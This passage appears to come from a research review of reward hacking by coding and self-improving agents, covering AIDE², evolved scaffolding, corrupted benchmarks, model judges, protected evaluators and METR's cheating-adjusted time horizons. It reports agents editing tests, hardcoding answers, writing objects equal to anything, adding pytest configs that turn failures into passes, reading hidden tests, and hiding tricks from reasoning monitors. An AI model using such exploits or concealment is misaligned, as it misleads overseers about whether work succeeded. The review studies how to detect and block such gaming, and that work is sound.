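The fall over the whole run is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between the final agent and AIDE_human is well within noise, so it provides little evidence that the evolved agent games less than the human-built one.

The cases are probably not fully independent, because several involve the same training program and may share a cause of failure, which would make the true uncertainty larger. But all the agents faced the same cases, so comparing them case by case could give a clearer answer. The net fall was nine cases. If only nine cases changed and all of them improved, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 256 tries. If 21 improved and 12 got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in six tries.

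As in Weco's earlier kernel study, the definition counts some honest work as gaming. This affects all the agents, so the change in the rate is more informative than its level. But an agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speed-ups, because a kernel with no visible gain can't count as reward hacking.

Weco also sells the kind of agent it was testing. AI Engineer's directory of organisations lists two of the study's authors, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, as Weco's chief executive and chief technology officer. An independent replication would therefore be useful, particularly because all the evolved agents in the comparison came from a single run.

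### Possible causes of the fall

Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced the gaming rate. One candidate is a reminder in the final agent's code-generation prompts that a private test will score the solution, along with an instruction to prefer general approaches. Similar wording could easily carry over to kernels.

The new search policy is another possible explanation. The starting agent always built on the version with the highest public score, so one successful exploit could shape the rest of the search. The final agent chooses among five broad strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and often builds on a version that doesn't have the highest score.

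A third mechanism can be ruled out. The final agent penalises versions whose scores are far from the median of the best ones, to avoid choosing a lucky result. The penalty doesn't change how the versions rank, and when the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which version the agent chose.

A simple test would be to add only the instruction to the starting agent. If the rate then fell to about 32%, most of the improvement would come from a sentence that a developer could have written before the run. Testing the effect of private scores would require repeating the whole run with an outer loop that selects on public scores. Without that comparison, the results are consistent with private selection reducing gaming, but don't establish that it did.

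### Longer searches and later generations

AIDE²'s falling rate doesn't necessarily conflict with *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, because the two studies made different comparisons. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents whose own code stayed the same searched for better kernels, and the gap between visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 to 57.8 points between steps 10 and 100 of the search. AIDE² compared different versions of the agent, each given a search of the same length.

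Gaming can grow over the steps of a search while shrinking from one version of the agent to the next. Suppose each step has a fixed chance of introducing an exploit that the search then keeps, and rewriting the agent cuts this chance from 4% to 2%.

| Steps in the search | Chance of an exploit, original agent | Chance of an exploit, rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 87% |

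The rewritten agent games less at both lengths, but it still games more as its search gets longer. The 20-step figures happen to be close to AIDE²'s measured rates. Real searches won't follow such a simple model, but it shows that a lower rate after 20 steps could offer little protection after 100.

The pressures on the two levels also differ. Within a search, the research agent sees only the public score, which rewards exploits as readily as improvements, while the outer loop selects between generations on the private score. This selection can make the agent more careful, but the agent still has an incentive to exploit the public score during each search.

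### Evolved scaffolding on new tasks

A rising benchmark score can mislead even without gaming, because the scaffolding may suit only the tasks used to develop it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using a published method that rewrites an agent's scaffolding based on records of its attempts. They ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands.

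They evolved scaffolding on 45 tasks, chose the best version using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate across three language models was 63.2% both before and after. No model's score changed by more than 1.4 points, which is about one attempt in 68.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting. The flat result is good evidence against a large general improvement, but weaker evidence of overfitting, because the gain was small even when they used all 89 tasks for both evolution and testing. In that case, the single-attempt success rate rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%.

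They also compared evolution with simpler methods that used the same number of attempts. In the figures below, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests.

| Use of five attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Revise the solution after each attempt | 87.1% |
| Make five separate attempts | 82.0% |
| Revise the shared scaffolding after each round | 79.0% |

Evolution therefore did worse than just trying again. When a study reports the best result of an evolutionary search without this comparison, the benefit of extra attempts can look like the benefit of better scaffolding.

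The results were better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its scaffolding as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapted its scaffolding to each game separately, and the researchers scored it on the same game. This is useful for winning that game, but it doesn't show that the scaffolding would help with others.

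*Self-Harness* (2026) reports more general gains. Its agents improved on both the tasks used to propose changes and a held-out set, in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0%, was for GLM-5 on AppWorld. But the system rejected any change that lowered the score on either set, so the "held-out" tasks helped determine which changes were kept. A gain of 40 points is too large to dismiss as luck, but measuring the gains without selection bias would have required a third set of tasks.

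The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the model that rewrites the scaffolding separately from the model that uses it. They scored each task before the system could learn from it, so an agent could not benefit from having already seen that task.

Gains depended more on which model used the scaffolding than on which model rewrote it. On every benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst rewriters differed by at most 3.1 points. Among the models using the scaffolding on SWE-bench Verified, the mid-level Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Weak models often failed to load or follow the new instructions, while strong ones had less room to improve.

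The gains for the strongest and weakest models may be smaller than they look, because Lin and colleagues reported each model's best result from three rewriters. Even if the rewriters had no effect, and each result had a standard error of 2 points, the best of three would show an average gain of about 1.7 points.

The way a system edits its scaffolding may also matter. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a system overfits when it rewrites all of its scaffolding at once, and does better on new tasks when it changes one part at a time and checks each change. Their experiments used SWE-bench Lite, one of the benchmarks in which UTBoost found weak tests, so the comparison needs repeating with stronger tests.

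### Faults left by a corrupted benchmark

Tampering with a benchmark can also do lasting damage. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) exposed three self-modifying agents, the DGM, SICA and Hyperagents, to benchmarks they had deliberately corrupted. In some experiments, the evolved agents went on to write insecure code for ordinary tasks, while agents evolved on clean versions of the benchmarks did not. The outcome depended on the fault introduced, the language model and the agent's design.

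The faults often survived further evolution on clean benchmarks, and even on a general security benchmark. A benchmark designed to penalise the specific fault worked better, but only one of the three systems removed the fault completely. This fits the expectation that selection preserves whatever doesn't lower the score, so a fault can survive a clean benchmark if none of the tasks penalises it. A developer who doesn't know about the fault is unlikely to add such a task.

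The DGM was harder to corrupt than the other two. Roesner and Kohno got their result only after changing its instructions, which told it to propose only general improvements. As far as they know, the protection from these instructions was accidental, since the instructions had no security purpose. They also caution that the language models and the scaffolding varied together across their experiments, so they can't be certain the instructions made the difference.

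While preparing these tests, Roesner and Kohno found an unrelated flaw in how both the DGM and Hyperagents ran Polyglot-style exercises. The version history of the files given to the agent still contained the hidden tests and reference solutions. In some early runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked them up. Roesner and Kohno removed the history and told the developers of Hyperagents, who confirmed the problem. The older models in the original studies may never have looked there, so the exploit might have appeared only when someone ran the same scaffolding with a more capable model.

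## What the available checks detect and miss

Developers can guard against gaming by running the program on further inputs, reading its code, securing the evaluator, or reviewing the record of how the agent did the work. Each of these checks misses some exploits, and a search tends to keep those exploits.

Checks on further inputs, such as held-out tests and comparisons with a reference program, need the correct outputs for those inputs, which is why generated tests helped program repair so little. A person or a model judge, which is a language model that classifies a submission as honest or gamed, can instead read the code. This doesn't require the correct outputs, but the reader has to understand what the code does.

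Securing the evaluator means making test files read-only, scoring the program in a separate process, or writing logs from code that the agent can't edit. These measures mostly prevent exploits rather than reveal them. The record of the agent's work includes its commands, its edits and, if the agent is a language model, its written reasoning.

The table applies each group to four exploits from earlier sections. Cells marked "reported" describe what researchers found. The others are inferences from how each exploit worked.

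| Exploit | Further inputs | The code | The evaluator | The record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program that outputs nothing | More lists with the same check miss it; a comparison with a working sorting program catches it | A reviewer should notice it | Protection has no effect, because the check runs as written | The list of edits shows the change |
| Deleted reference file | New tests catch it if their expected outputs are out of the program's reach | A reviewer could notice it, but the repair was in compiled or assembly code | A read-only file prevents it | A log of file operations shows the deletion |
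| Lookup-table compiler | It passes 0% of held-out tests (reported) | Researchers recognised the table when they read the program (reported) | Read-only tests don't prevent it, because the agent only had to read them | A log of commands shows the calls to GCC |
| Removed markers | More tasks with the same detector miss it | A reviewer should notice the change to the logging code | Markers written outside the editable code prevent it | The history of changes made it easy to spot (reported) |

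Reading the code is the only check that could plausibly catch all four without special preparation. Its value depends on how often the reader catches them, and for long searches the reader will usually have to be a model.

### Model judges on short programs

EvilGenie compared several checks on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agents could read and edit the test files. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and watched for changes to the test files. They also gave model judges the problem and the final code, then reviewed the submissions that any check flagged.

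They compared the judges on 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they count as reward hacks. The judge based on GPT-5 missed two of the hacks and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge didn't see the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one may have looked like an honest mistake. On the problems with sound tests, the judge missed no hacks and wrongly flagged one submission.

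The held-out tests did worse. This check flags a program that passes every visible test but fails a held-out one. On the sound problems, the two agents hardcoded answers four times, and the check caught two of these cases. It missed the other two because those programs also failed some visible tests. It also flagged three legitimate programs that each failed one held-out test, and it missed three heuristic solutions that passed every test.

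Gabor and colleagues call the judges highly effective, but there were only four clear cases. A judge that missed 37% of exploits would still have about a 16% chance of catching all four. The researchers also only spot-checked the submissions that no check had flagged, so they could have missed an exploit that evaded every check.

For a search loop, the held-out tests' two misses are less worrying than the three heuristic solutions. A loop that returns only programs with a perfect visible score would have rejected both misses, but it would have accepted the heuristic solutions, which would also have passed the held-out tests.

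False alarms also become a problem when gaming is rare. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues cite for comparison, 18 of 789 runs involved reward hacking. The detection method missed 16.7% of the hacks and flagged 4.6% of the other runs. At those rates it would flag about 15 runs with hacks and 35 without, so someone would have to review all 50 to find the 15.

### Why EvilGenie and SpecBench favour different checks

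Held-out tests revealed more in SpecBench than in EvilGenie, partly because they differed more from the visible tests. EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random sample of the same suite, so a heuristic that fits the visible 70% has a good chance of fitting the rest. SpecBench's held-out tests mostly combine features, so code that fits only the visible tests is much more likely to fail them.

The programs differ too. A contest solution is one short file, so a table of hardcoded answers is easy to spot. A judge could read every line of a large SpecBench program whose features don't work together and not find one that looks like cheating.

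Each benchmark also defines gaming in a way that suits the check it favours. Zhao and colleagues define gaming in SpecBench by the shortfall on held-out tests, so those tests can't miss it. Gabor and colleagues identified gaming by reading submissions, which suits a judge that also reads them. Zhao and colleagues did not test a judge, so neither benchmark shows how the two checks would compare on large programs.

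### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) label gaming without either kind of check by altering existing tests to contradict the written task. In one version of each task, a test requires a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. They instruct the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. An agent that passes the altered tests must therefore have violated the description.

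The 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks each have two versions, one with a wrong value in the tests and one with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognised the test input and handled it as a special case, or counted calls so that they could return two answers for the same input. GPT-5 also wrote an object that counts as equal to any text, which satisfies two contradictory comparisons.

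The claim that any pass proves gaming is nearly right, but a few programs still passed when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, mostly because their code was general enough to handle unexpected tests. Gabor and colleagues also argue that correcting a wrong test can be desirable, although the agents here were explicitly told not to.

The rates don't apply to ordinary work, because an agent that can't pass honestly has an unusually strong incentive to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in a task so that software can detect their use with certainty. This method also gives reliable labels, but only for exploits that someone thought to plant.

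On small LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Adding an option to stop and ask for human help cut it further, to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Because their labels were reliable, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how many exploits a judge misses. They gave transcripts of the passing runs to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

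This is the best available evidence that judges do worse on larger projects, although the exploits also differed. In one case the judge missed, the task was to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave priority to the outdated name and justified this as "backward compatibility", which the judge accepted.

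### What 63% means on TRACE

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on a wider range of exploits. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with exploits and 249 without. The exploits cover 54 categories, from edited tests to manipulated time limits. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

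GPT-5.2 did best, with a "detection rate" of 63% when given several sessions together and 45% when given one at a time. Deshpande and colleagues describe the first figure as the share of exploits found, but they define the rate as macro F1. The F1 score for exploits combines the share of flagged sessions that contain exploits with the share of exploits that the judge flags. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for honest sessions.

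Very different judges could therefore score 63%. On the full set of 517 sessions, a judge with no false alarms would reach that score by finding about 35% of the exploits. A judge that found 95% of them would get the same score if it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the honest sessions. On single sessions, GPT-5.2 scored below the roughly 50% expected from coin tosses.

The improvement from comparing sessions is more informative, because every judge was scored in the same way. A search loop already produces many attempts at the same task, so such comparisons are easy to arrange. But the judges were worse at identifying exploits when a larger share of the sessions in a group contained them. As an exploit spreads through a search's population, the judge will have fewer legitimate attempts to compare it with.

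Adding a second model as a judge may catch few extra exploits. The three best judges gave the same verdict in 90.9% of cases, so they probably missed many of the same exploits. Judges often excused an exploit because the user had accepted it or because the agent had been open about it. These results come from invented sessions, and real exploits may be easier or harder to recognise.

### What a protected evaluator leaves open

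Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance. This stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main method, but an agent could still read a test and write code for that one case. In the DGM's hallucination experiment, hiding the checking functions also reduced gaming but did not end it.

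Hu and colleagues show in more detail what a separate scoring process can block. Their ordinary evaluator used pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and ran it together with the agent's files. This allowed three tricks:

- end the test run early and report success
- return an object that counts as equal to anything
- add a configuration file that reports failures as passes

The strict evaluator loads the solution in its own process, calls the function directly and compares the result with the expected answer as text. Ending early now produces no result, the special object no longer controls the comparison, and pytest's configuration file never loads. Hardcoded answers still pass because the function returns the expected text. Agents trained from two of the four models studied sometimes passed the strict evaluator by hardcoding answers.

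The strict evaluator can also reject a program for reasons other than hacking. Hu and colleagues therefore count a submission as a hack only if it passes the ordinary evaluator, fails the strict one, and contains one of the three tricks their code scan looks for. The scan alone could flag code that never ran or wasn't needed. Requiring both kinds of evidence reduces false positives, but the rule can't identify any other trick.

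### What the agent's reasoning leaves out

Unlike a model's written reasoning, a log of commands is fairly reliable if the agent can't edit it. Hu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether the reasoning behind confirmed hacks mentioned the trick. Among agents whose training prompts didn't mention hacking, those based on two Qwen models hid or disguised the trick about 30% of the time, and those based on Llama and Gemma did so almost every time.

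The reward covered passing the tests and using the right format for the reasoning. Nobody had trained these agents to conceal anything, but the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning described the code accurately. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed most of the hacks by the Llama and Gemma agents, even though a simple scan of their code found them.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes measuring how much effort the reasoning takes instead of relying on its content. In mathematics and coding tasks, the method, called TRACE (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), detected hacks that the reasoning did not mention. It could complement a judge that reads the code, since the two use different evidence.

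### How a search wears down a detector

Detection studies measure how often a judge catches an exploit in a single submission. But a search may produce thousands of submissions, and one missed exploit with a high score is enough to win.

Suppose a share h of candidates are exploits that outrank all honest code, and the detector misses a share m of them. Each candidate then has a probability hm of being an undetected exploit. The chance of at least one among N independent candidates is

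1 − (1 − hm)^N.

The next table assumes that 1% of candidates are exploits. The lowest miss rate comes from the judges' best result on LiveCodeBench, and the highest comes from their worst result on SWE-bench.

| Share of exploits missed | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 37% | 4% | 31% | 98% |
| 58% | 6% | 44% | 99.7% |

The middle figure, 37%, is 100% minus TRACE's 63%. TRACE didn't measure a miss rate, but 37% is within the 35% to 43% that Claude Opus 4 missed on SWE-bench. With 1,000 candidates, the search would produce fewer than four undetected exploits on average, but it would return one of them 98% of the time because they have the highest scores. To keep that chance below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of exploits.

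The calculation assumes that the loop discards every candidate the detector flags, which Weco's retrospection did not do, and returns the best of the rest. It also assumes that h and m stay fixed and that candidates are independent, which is rarely true when later candidates build on earlier ones. If all the exploits in one search were of the same kind, and the detector either always caught that kind or always missed it, the chance would level off at 37%. If the search learned from its rejected candidates, it could move towards exploits that the detector misses, which would raise m.

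A developer can limit this risk by keeping the detector out of the search loop. If the detector checks only the final program and a flag ends the project, the chance of accepting an exploit is about 23% after 100 candidates and 37% after 1,000, and it can't go any higher. Restarting the search until a program passes would recreate the original problem, and AIDE²'s repeated use of its private scores has a similar weakness.

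### Does finite evaluation make gaming inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that better checks can reduce gaming but never eliminate it. In their model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, such as speed, correctness and readability, and the evaluator covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each.

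The developer gives dimension i a weight wᵢ. The evaluator rewards a measured dimension with weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and says how far the score, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives the agent. Compared with the developer's weights, the unmeasured dimensions always come out lowest. The agent therefore moves effort away from them, and the result is worse than the best it could have achieved.

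This part of the argument works, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that it applies a 1991 result from economics about employees some of whose tasks are hard to measure. But it counts even very mild failures as reward hacking, such as an agent writing correct code but slightly neglecting the documentation. The proof also doesn't show how large the loss is.

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about agents with many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. They conclude that as coverage falls towards zero, the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage.

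That conclusion requires the distortion to keep growing as coverage falls, and their first result doesn't prove this. A simple case shows that it can fail. Let every dimension matter equally, let the reward weight equal the developer's weight of 1, and let quality be the square root of effort. If c is the share of dimensions covered and b = 1 − λ, the agent achieves this fraction of the best possible result:

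(c + (1 − c)b) ÷ √(c + (1 − c)b²).

| Share of dimensions covered | Loss with λ = 0.8 | Loss with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 29% |
| 10% | 24% | 68% |
| 1% | 7% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 97% |

With λ = 0.8, the loss rises at first and then falls almost to zero, because the few measured dimensions can't absorb much of the agent's effort and its remaining concern for the developer's aims guides the rest. With λ = 1, the agent ignores everything the evaluator doesn't measure, and the loss keeps growing. Wang and Huang's model excludes λ = 1, but that case is closer to a search like GenProg's, which selects on the score alone. Their strongest claim therefore fits blind search better than an agent that also tries to do what the developer asked.

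An overall judgement of the whole task can depend on every dimension, even if it is a single score. They argue that such a score covers only one dimension and so can't help, but the developer's own objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all N dimensions. An agent that maximised it would have no reason to neglect any of them. The practical difficulty is finding a score that matches the objective, however many numbers the evaluator reports.

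An older result also limits the claim of inevitability. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent chooses from a finite set of policies, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true objective and can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with a minor correction. The theorem seems to apply to a search that picks from a finite list of programs. For example, a score of one for fully correct programs and zero for all others would never rank a worse program above a better one. But the theorem doesn't help anyone build such a score, which here would require a perfect test oracle.

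Wang and Huang's proofs assume a fixed evaluator, so they don't cover tampering. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will start to produce work that is deliberately hard to evaluate, but this conjecture doesn't cover changes to the evaluator's code or files either. GenProg deleted a reference file through random edits, so that kind of tampering needs very little capability.

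### One model with three scores

An evaluator that detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model uses bugs in the evaluation or strategies that the task forbids.

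| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

Buntz (2026) reports these figures in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* and adds that METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about how to count cheating on the longest tasks could change the estimate substantially.

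In one exploit, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Held-out tests lose their value if a running submission can read them and send information back to the agent, so they need a protected evaluator too.

METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to review and approve the post. METR notes that prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which makes comparisons with evaluations that use a different set-up harder.

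Even the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high, because any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as success.
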